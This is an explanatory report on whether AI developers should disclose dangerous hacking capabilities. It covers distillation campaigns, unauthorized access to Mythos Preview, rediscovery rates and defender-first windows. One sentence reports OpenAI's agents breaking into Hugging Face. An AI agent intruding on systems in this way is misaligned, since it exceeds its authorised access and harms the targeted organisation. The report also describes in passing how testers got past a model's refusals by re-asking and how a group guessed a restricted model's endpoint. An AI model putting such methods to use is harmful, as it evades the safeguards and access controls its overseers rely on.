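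Alibaba is the best candidate for an exception. Anthropic told US senators in a letter that an Alibaba campaign of 28.8 million exchanges ran from April through June, so it began in the month of the Mythos announcement (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, 2026). Anthropic also wrote that distillation could speed up China's progress towards Mythos Preview's capabilities (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Yet Alibaba's prompts went to Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026), which Anthropic sold to the public. The announcement may have made Alibaba more eager to catch up, but other Chinese developers were already copying Claude on a large scale before April, and Alibaba had the same commercial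 reasons to do so.

China rejects the accusations. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a common practice that American companies use too. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, since it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. The US agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but EconoTimes points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much of China's progress comes from it.

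Better defences seem to have made a large difference, even though Anthropic's models remained as famous as ever. The company reported that by October new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%.

### The Discord group and Mythos Preview

The only reported break-in involving Mythos Preview itself was simple. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. It kept using the model for about two weeks, until Bloomberg published its report.

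Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access was very probably real. But the group could only use the model, and nothing in the reports suggests it copied the weights.

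The evidence is mixed on whether the group chose Mythos Preview because of the publicity. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Through Vendor System* reports that members told Bloomberg they were testing unreleased models and weren't using them for hacking. People who do that would have wanted a new Anthropic model whether or not anyone called it dangerous. But the timing suggests that publicity mattered, because the group got in on the day of the announcement, although some of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for weeks. The announcement may have prompted the attempt, or the contractor's systems may only have begun to host the model that day. *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model* (Doyle, 2026) reports instead that the group made many attempts after the model's debut. That would fit a response to publicity better,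 but it is hard to reconcile with success on the first day.

Publicity may explain the timing, but the group got in through a contractor's access and a predictable address. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts rated badly configured systems and exposed credentials as weaknesses that even amateurs could exploit. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable once about 40 companies, and probably thousands of their employees, had access. A secret programme for the same defenders would have carried much of the same risk, because Anthropic would still have had to give them the model.

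Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is a reasonable assumption for a defender, but it isn't evidence that China got in.

### Sabotage by a frightened state

A state that can't steal a rival's AI model or catch up with it could instead try to stop the rival from finishing it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than any human would threaten its rivals' survival. It could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. They conclude that rivals would disable the project before it was finished.

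Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or weights. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They think sabotage is much easier than defence. A data centre above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build. In their view, a state should expect to lose its project if even one rival considers the risk unacceptable, so sensible states won't try for a monopoly.

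On this argument, an announcement is dangerous if it persuades a rival that the announcer is close to dominance. A warning about hacking ability could do that, since Hendrycks and colleagues list a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure among the breakthroughs that states would fear. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state can race for superhuman AI without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what such AI would mean, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. A dramatic warning could undermine all three conditions. But a warning that showed a lead of only a few months might strengthen a rival's belief that it can still win, and a rival that expects to catch up soon has less reason to risk a war.

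Concealment can also be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours alone could make a state fear that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a decisive lead. If the rival would announce such a lead 80% of the time, and never falsely, then hearing nothing lowers the government's estimate to about 2%. The estimate would stay at 10% if the rival would always hide its lead. A government therefore has less reason to fear a silent rival if that rival is usually open about its capabilities, though an announcement would cause sudden alarm.

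However, companies' blog posts shouldn't reassure a government much, since the projects it fears most might be secret state ones. Hendrycks and colleagues favour inspections, which would let rivals distinguish a dangerous project from data centres that only run consumer chatbots. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a project of the necessary size. If they are right, rivals would have learned of it from satellites and spies long before any announcement, and a warning would mainly affect how urgent the threat seemed.

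The historical evidence for the theory is limited. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Even a state badly frightened by a rival's progress may decide that sabotage is too risky. None of the 2026 cases described above involved sabotage, although sabotage of a training run might go unnoticed because such runs often go wrong on their own.

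### Breaches nobody hears about

Leading AI companies were targets of theft before they began publishing alarming findings about their models. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). An insider like that already knows what his employer has, so a ban on public warnings would not stop him.

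Secrecy can also hide poor security from people who might demand fixes. The public learned about the Discord group from Bloomberg, not from Anthropic, and Fortune was the first to report the March lapse that had exposed details of Mythos. Anthropic had called the model too dangerous to release before the Discord break-in, which gave journalists an extra reason to pursue such stories. If a company had never mentioned such a model, a break-in through one of its contractors might have attracted little or no attention.

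Publicising a breach has drawbacks too, since other attackers learn which contractors are careless. A company can reduce them by fixing the weakness before publicising the breach, as software maintainers do with flaws. It could also report the breach confidentially to a regulator, which would work if the regulator had the power and expertise to insist on repairs. Anthropic shared technical indicators of distillation attacks with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and also published a general account so that everyone affected could see the evidence.

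## How long a dangerous capability can be kept secret

A dangerous finding can also get out without a break-in. Insiders can leak it, deliberately or by mistake. Anthropic, for example, accidentally published details of Mythos in March. Another developer can make the same discovery independently. Outsiders can also infer the finding from its holder's behaviour, such as when a company abruptly stops publishing on a subject or rushes out a fix.

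Security fixes have become especially likely to reveal how to attack software that hasn't been updated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Firefox's developers had published the code for some security fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. GLM-5.3 turned those fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

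The harm from a second discovery depends on who makes it. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in internet cryptography and withheld the method, so neither discovery put the public in immediate danger. For practical purposes, a secret lasts until someone who will misuse or publish it learns it.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose thieves would obtain a certain secret at a rate of 0.1 a year, insiders would leak it at a rate of 0.2, and other developers would rediscover it at a rate of 0.7. (These numbers are invented.) A rate of 0.1 a year means that the chance of a theft on any given day is about 0.1/365, however long the secret has already lasted. The chance of getting through *t* years without a theft is then e^(−0.1*t*). If the risks are independent, the chance that the secret survives all of them is

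e^(−0.1*t*) × e^(−0.2*t*) × e^(−0.7*t*) = e^(−(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7)*t*) = e^(−*t*)

So independent rates add up, here to 1 a year. The average life of a secret is 1 divided by the total rate, or one year here. Individual secrets vary a lot around the average. This one has a 22% chance of ending within three months and a 37% chance of lasting more than a year.

If a public announcement doubles the rate of rediscovery to 1.4, the total rises to 1.7 and the secret's average life falls by about five months, to 1/1.7 years, or about seven months. If the announcement also doubled the rate of theft, the average would fall by only about 12 more days. Perfect protection against theft would have extended the original year by only about 40 days. When competitors are likely to rediscover something soon, better security does little to keep it secret. It may still be worthwhile, because a thief gets a finished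 model that a competitor would have to build.

Other developers can rediscover a capability by searching for it or just by building better models. An announcement encourages those who are searching. It probably does much less to speed up general progress, which would have led them to the capability anyway. In the table, theft and leaks stay at 0.1 and 0.2 a year, and an announcement is assumed to double deliberate search but change nothing else.

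| Rediscovery by deliberate search (per year) | Rediscovery through general progress (per year) | Average life without an announcement | Average life with one | Cost of publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 12 months | 7.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 months | 8.6 months | 3.4 months |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 12 months | 10.9 months | 1.1 months |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 months | 3.5 months | 3 days |

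In the last row, the field moves so fast that the secret would last less than four months whatever the developer did, so an announcement would make little difference.

The table doesn't account for the money an announcement might draw into the field, which would speed up general progress and make publicity more harmful. But word that a secret exists may also leak even if the developer says nothing, as it did with Mythos. The leak would then encourage the same searchers as an announcement, so the announcement would do less additional harm than the table suggests.

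### How often two people find the same flaw

Rates of independent rediscovery are hard to measure for AI capabilities, but security researchers have measured how often two people find the same software flaw. These rates matter to governments because a spy agency that finds a flaw can either keep it for its own use or tell the software's maker, who will fix it. US officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to tell the maker if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough.

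*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined 207 exploits (attack programs) that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Each relied on at least one flaw that was not public when the group found it. Other people found and disclosed 5.76% of these flaws in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

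Ablon and Bogart estimated how long flaws stay secret from the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and a clear status as either secret or public. A constant-rate model like the one above fitted these reasonably well and gave an average of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval: 5.4 to 8.8). A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. No feature of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would stay secret, though with so few cases Ablon and Bogart could easily have missed one.

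Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery in the records of four software projects. They examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, and counted how many at least two parties had found independently before the public learned of them. The share was 12.7% overall. It was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android phone software, but only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that supplied just 57 of the flaws. Rediscovery was also quick, with 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws found a second time within three months of the first report.

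The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted every case in which two parties reported the same flaw, and many of those parties were looking at the same popular products, often with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled private group had chosen to build attacks on. They suggest that such a group looks for different flaws and uses different methods, since automatic testing often finds different flaws than people do by studying the code. Their sample was also much smaller, and other researchers can't check it because the data are private.

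Herr and colleagues think their method misses some rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a fix is public, and criminals have little reason to report it at all. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two groups found it within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The first version of their paper also overcounted some rediscoveries, because it included duplicate reports that Google's own testing software had generated. Correcting this lowered the Chrome figure by about three percentage points.

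The estimates disagree less than they seem to, at least over a full year. An average life of 6.9 years implies a discovery rate of about 0.145 a year, so others should find about 13% of the flaws within a year. That is more than double the 5.76% that people usually quote from the RAND study, and close to what Herr and colleagues found. The two RAND figures probably differ mainly because the 5.76% is a median across years that varied widely and counts flaws of uncertain status that the survival estimate leaves out. The main disagreement is about the first three months, for which even the constant-rate model predicts only about 3.5%.

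That disagreement matters a lot to anyone holding many secret flaws, as Anthropic was in April. Others would find about nine of 1,000 such flaws within three months at RAND's median rate, 95 at Chrome's rate and 202 at Android's. Even at the lowest rate, the holder can expect others to find a few before most software makers finish their repairs.

Both studies date from before AI models could find flaws on a large scale, and the models have probably made rediscovery more common. Ablon and Bogart note that even deeply buried flaws could be rediscovered often if researchers used the same techniques. Two attackers who run the same model on the same code are using the same technique. A flaw that only the best model can find may therefore be fairly likely to stay secret until a comparable model becomes widely available, and then many people may find it within weeks.

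### How far open-weight models lag behind

The strongest models are mostly *closed*, meaning that customers can use them only through servers run by the developer or its partners, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer can't take it back. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, nearly everyone has access to it.

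In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of February, but on longer simulated attacks it only matched a closed model from the previous November. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times.

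More recent estimates are similar. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on its index of hacking ability. Open-weight models seem to be closer in general ability, where Epoch AI put their average lag from January to May 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

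Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. The longer figure is probably a better guide to when an open-weight model could carry out a real attack.

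The lag is also an average from periods of ordinary progress and may not hold for an unusual jump in capability. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the big advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

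None of these figures measures how long a capability would stay exclusive if its developer said nothing. The researchers measured the lag while the leading companies were announcing their models, publishing their scores and selling access, which competitors used for distillation. The lag would presumably have been longer if the companies had kept everything to themselves. It also leaves out the weeks or months a developer may have a capability before release. But other companies with closed models may catch up much sooner, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement.

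A lag also differs from the constant rates in the earlier example. If secrets lasted six months on average and ended at a constant rate, 39% would end within three months. But if open-weight developers reliably needed about six months to catch up, almost no secret would end because they had caught up in the first three months. Defenders could then plan around a rough date, although a theft or leak could still surprise them.

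OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so a lag of six to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent in March or early April 2027. The August warning gave defenders 27 days' notice. Unless it also brought the open-weight equivalent forward by at least that much, it gave them more time to prepare between learning of the danger and facing it. The warning could have sped up open-weight developers by that much, but they were already working as fast as their resources allowed, and many of them probably learned more from Astra's release than from the warning.

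### Secrets that lasted and secrets that didn't

Some technical secrets have lasted much longer than AI developers can expect to keep theirs. In 1974, IBM researchers were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for its unclassified data. During this work they discovered a powerful attack on ciphers, now called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted messages differ, which can reveal the key.

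IBM strengthened DES against the technique. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which apparently knew of it already, asked the company to keep it quiet because it would work against many other ciphers. The secret lasted about 16 years, until the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed the story in 1994.

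Outsiders had a clue for most of that time, since the design of DES was public. IBM had chosen some of the cipher's internal tables to resist the attack and refused to explain the choice. Critics noticed the refusal, but many guessed that the NSA had planted a weakness, when the tables actually made the cipher stronger. So people can correctly infer that someone is hiding something and still be quite wrong about what it is.

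Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept public-key cryptography to itself for a shorter time. The technique lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, published the idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman reinvented Cocks's method, now known as RSA. Outsiders had therefore matched each of GCHQ's discoveries within two to six years, though GCHQ kept its earlier work secret until 1997.

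IBM's secret lasted much longer, but chance could account for the whole difference. If both kinds of secret lasted eight years on average and ended at a constant rate, about 14% would last more than 16 years and 39% would last less than four. Civilians' motives don't clearly explain the difference. The growth of computer networks in the 1970s gave them a strong motive to work on public-key cryptography, but they also had a strong motive to look for weaknesses in DES, and they still took 16 years to find IBM's technique.

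The historical record also makes secrecy look less reliable than it is, because it leaves out secrets that nobody has revealed yet. The RAND study largely avoids this problem, since about a third of its exploits relied on flaws that were still secret in current versions of the software when Ablon and Bogart examined them.

The American effort to hide research on nuclear fission failed in a different way. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on the subject. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and reported it in an American journal. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and nothing new on fission from people who had published on it often two years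 earlier. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

Withholding the papers protected the Americans' results but revealed how important the subject had become. This may have made little difference, since Soviet spies had already reported Britain's plans. Still, AI companies could easily make the same mistake. If a company that published hacking scores for every model left them out for one, competitors would infer that the model was dangerously good at hacking. The company could avoid this by never publishing such scores, but then the public would know less about all its models, including the ones that aren't dangerous.

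OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 is the closest precedent for an AI model. In February 2019 the company announced that GPT-2 could write convincing text and that it would withhold the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. On 22 August, about six months after the announcement, two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

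OpenAI had published a paper describing GPT-2's design and how it gathered the training data, so it was mainly withholding the finished model, not the method. The episode is therefore little evidence of how long a closely guarded method would stay secret. It shows how quickly outsiders can copy a model when they know the method and can afford the computing. A copy of Astra would cost vastly more, which rules out a pair of researchers but not a large company or a government.

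### What a few months are worth

A delay has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because attackers go without the capability for that long. But if hospitals are just as vulnerable when the delay ends, most of the attacks will still happen, only later. The delay is much more valuable if someone repairs the hospitals' systems in the meantime.

At the invented rates, the secret has a 72% chance of lasting through a four-month repair if the developer makes no public announcement, and a 57% chance if it makes one. But if the developer tells nobody, the longer secrecy provides no protection, because defenders have no reason to start the repair.

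Only the defenders who receive a confidential report get the 72% chance. By this estimate, a public warning protects more systems if it leads people to repair at least 26% more of them than a confidential report would. Every extra recipient of a confidential report makes a leak more likely. If the report doubled the rate of leaks, the 72% chance would fall to 67%, and a public warning would need to lead to only 18% more repairs. A confidential report is clearly better for a flaw in one company's product, because nearly everyone who has to act works for that company. But if a capability threatens every hospital and water company, a public warning could easily reach several times as many of the people who need to act.

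Security professionals have long planned for secrets to get out. As Hall and colleagues recount, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the design. Researchers now apply similar thinking to software flaws. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Secrecy is useful while the maker works on the fix, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason not to delay.

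The same test distinguishes the two old cryptographic secrets better than comparing how long they lasted. IBM used its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to build a cipher that withstood the technique well even after it became public. While it was secret, though, designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that the technique could break, including FEAL, which Japan's telephone company NTT published in 1987. GCHQ had public-key cryptography years before anyone else but made little practical use of it before outsiders published it.

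## What defenders can do with early notice

IBM could act on differential cryptanalysis at once because it was still designing the cipher it wanted to protect. Most defenders learn of a danger when the vulnerable system is already in use, and they may have no fix or nobody to apply it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what determines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Most of the same factors apply to a warning about an AI system, since it is also a kind of publication.

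### When a warning favours defence

Publication gives little help to attackers or defenders who would soon have learned the same information anyway. It also helps only those who can understand and use the information. A hospital with two IT staff can do much less with a technical report than a gang that breaks into networks for a living. Defenders also need a remedy that works and reaches everyone at risk before the attackers do.

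Software flaws are usually easy to fix. The maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to millions of machines over the internet at almost no cost. The main drawback is that attackers can use a patch to find the flaw, as the test with Firefox's unshipped fixes demonstrated.

Biological threats are much harder to defend against. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days. That December, regulators authorised the first vaccines to pass large trials, and a year later only about half of the world's people had received a full course. Even this was unusually fast, partly because of years of earlier research on related viruses. A warning that an AI model could help someone design a new virus would give vaccine developers even less to work with, since they wouldn't know which virus to expect.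 It could still help companies that make DNA to order, which can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and governments deciding how many masks to stockpile. An AI developer could brief the largest DNA companies confidentially, but a public vaccination campaign would be very hard to keep secret.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work. They think too many of the conclusions in the debate within AI come from computer security.

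When an AI model can find software flaws at scale, software makers can patch each flaw it finds, but patches don't remove its ability to find more. A confidential report to the maker can deal with a particular flaw, but anyone who runs a network needs to know about the wider threat.

### Whom withholding delays

Withholding something protects people only if attackers can't easily get it elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory that has built a dangerous AI model and must decide who may use it. The paper deals with releasing the model rather than news of it, so its results need some adjustment before they apply to warnings.

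If the laboratory restricts its model, other people will look for a *substitute*, another system or technique with roughly the same capability. Spies and well-funded gangs can steal the weights, distill the model, buy access through resellers or use a foreign model. Small companies and volunteer programmers often lack those options. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, just as secrets ended at a constant rate in the earlier example. In Commey's main example, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Restricting the model then delays defenders more than adversaries.

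In that example, an adversary has a 39% chance (e^(−0.95)) of still lacking a substitute after a year, and a defender has a 50% chance (e^(−0.70)). If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it gives defenders the larger expected gain by then. If the rates were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, the chances would be 82% and 22%, and release would mostly help the adversaries.

Commey doesn't treat adversaries' speed at finding substitutes as a sufficient reason to release a model. When a laboratory lets anyone download a model, amateur criminals, who could neither steal nor build one, gain nearly all of its capability. A model can also be more useful for attack than for defence. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, release still adds slightly more to what adversaries can do than to what defenders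 can do.

Commey compares four policies. The laboratory can keep the model restricted, let anyone download it immediately with safeguards, let anyone download it immediately with almost no safeguards, or start with a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders have a capability or finding before everyone else. With the figures in the main example, a window of about 1.7 years does best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards.

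Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, restriction in 18% and release with almost no safeguards in 7%. With a wider range of assumptions, restriction's share rose to 32%. The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and nobody has measured the real substitution rates. The model is more useful for identifying what a laboratory should find out before it decides.

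One incident shows how restrictions can hold up defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards flagged the real attack commands in the records as offensive. The team finished the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. Commey cautions that nobody has tested commercial and open-weight models under matched conditions, so we can't tell how common such refusals are or how much they delay defenders.

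### From releasing a model to releasing a finding

Commey's comparison of rates also applies fairly well to warnings. Attackers and defenders would each learn of the danger eventually, and a warning most helps whoever would have learned last. Foreign intelligence services watch the leading AI companies closely, but a water plant manager probably doesn't and, without a warning, might learn of the danger from an attack.

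The case against releasing a model applies less well to announcing its capabilities. Amateur criminals gain much from a model they can download, but very little from learning that a company has one they can't use. So a laboratory could reasonably refuse to release a model and still announce what it can do.

A warning also helps defenders less than the model itself would, because they still have to find and fix flaws with other tools or persuade the laboratory to give them access.

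Commey also assumes that each side's substitution rate stays the same whatever the laboratory does. But a warning can show adversaries that a capability is feasible and make them search harder, which may raise their rate. A confidential report that doesn't leak avoids this problem and is the closest equivalent of Commey's defender-first window.

### The odds that a head start works

A defender-first window works only if the defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Suppose defenders put their protection in place at a rate of *m* a year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of *s*, and the window lasts *w* years. The chance that the defenders finish in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is *m* e^(−*mt*) d*t*. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−*st*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window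 gives

∫₀^*w* *m* e^(−*mt*) e^(−*st*) d*t* = *m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*w*))

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. The fraction *m* / (*m* + *s*) is the chance that the defenders finish first.

The table uses Commey's rate of 0.95 for adversaries. Defenders who take six months on average have an *m* of 2.

| Defenders' average time | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | Unlimited window |
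|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 6 months | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |

Defenders who take six months on average have a 52% chance of success in a half-year window. Doubling their speed raises the chance to 74%. Keeping the window open forever at their original speed would raise it from 52% to only 68%, because adversaries may find a substitute while the defenders are still working. A laboratory choosing between a longer embargo and more engineers to write patches should therefore often choose the engineers.

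Even a long window can be nearly useless against fast adversaries. Commey gives an example in which defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window has an 11% chance of working, and an unlimited window would raise that chance by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The formula describes one typical defender. If ten suppliers work independently and each takes six months on average, each has a 68% chance of finishing before the adversaries in an unlimited window, but the chance that all ten do is only 29%. The lower figure is the relevant one if an attacker needs just one weak component to get into a system that uses components from all ten. If the suppliers protect separate systems, the average number that finish in time, about seven, is more useful.

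A public warning could speed up both sides, since more defenders would take the danger seriously and more adversaries would look for a substitute. If it doubled both rates, the defenders' chance of success in an unlimited window would stay at 68%, because it depends only on the ratio of *m* to *s*. In a half-year window, their chance would rise from 52% to 64%, because they would be less likely to run out of time. So a warning can be worthwhile even if it also speeds up adversaries.

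These figures are optimistic in some respects. Commey's formula assumes that the selected defenders don't leak what they know and that the protection works. It also treats a defender as safe once that protection is in place, but a hospital that has installed one patch out of fifty is still vulnerable.

### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

Researchers have studied how disclosure affects the speed of attackers and defenders in ordinary computer security, mostly with data from before 2012. The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out how long someone who finds a flaw should wait before publishing it. The software's maker needs time to write a patch, but a long wait gives it less reason to hurry and gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. Commey's defender-first window has the same structure, except that the risk in waiting comes from a substitute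 model becoming available.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang and two colleagues tested whether software companies patch a flaw faster once it is public. They used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was already public. That is a large increase in *m*, but companies hurried partly because attackers could also read about the flaw.

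Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) uses intrusion alerts from a security company's clients to compare attacks on flaws published in full with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target firms, though the total volume of attacks was about the same. People don't choose at random which flaws to publish in full, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

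Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers may take advantage of security staff who are already busy. If so, publishing thousands of AI-discovered flaws at the same time is risky, even if defenders could easily handle any one of them.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited software flaws before anyone disclosed them. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks increased by up to 100,000 times.

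Both sides of the debate can use this study. Secrecy left computer owners exposed for ten months to attackers they knew nothing about, but those attackers were few and probably chose their targets carefully. Publication brought in many more attackers but allowed owners to protect themselves. A count of attacks doesn't show how many succeeded, so we can't tell whether attacks did more damage before or after publication. The 312-day average is also imprecise because it comes from only 18 flaws.

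Attackers have become much faster since then. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw it fixed was 63 days in 2018 and 2019. That fell to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five in 2023. AI models that can turn a patch into a working attack will probably shorten the time further.

This changes how much notice is enough. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing the details or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The 45 days are meant to give users time to install the update, but by Mandiant's figures attackers now need only about five days to exploit a flaw. For most users, the race to patch therefore begins when the patch comes out, even if the maker learned of the flaw earlier.

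### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched when it announced Mythos Preview, is a large practical test of a defender-first window. It began with about 50 organisations. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced the addition of about 150 more from over 15 countries and said the company was shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

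The partners found many flaws in their own software. After about six weeks, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, found between April and July. Anthropic based this total on a survey that only some partners answered, so the true number is probably higher.

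Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and there is less public evidence about fixes than about discoveries. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches in a single release. Both companies have paid engineers who can change the code themselves.

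Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, the freely shared code that many companies build into their products. Anthropic has itself been scanning this code for flaws and publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows the totals as of 2 November, including flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | 100% |
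| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
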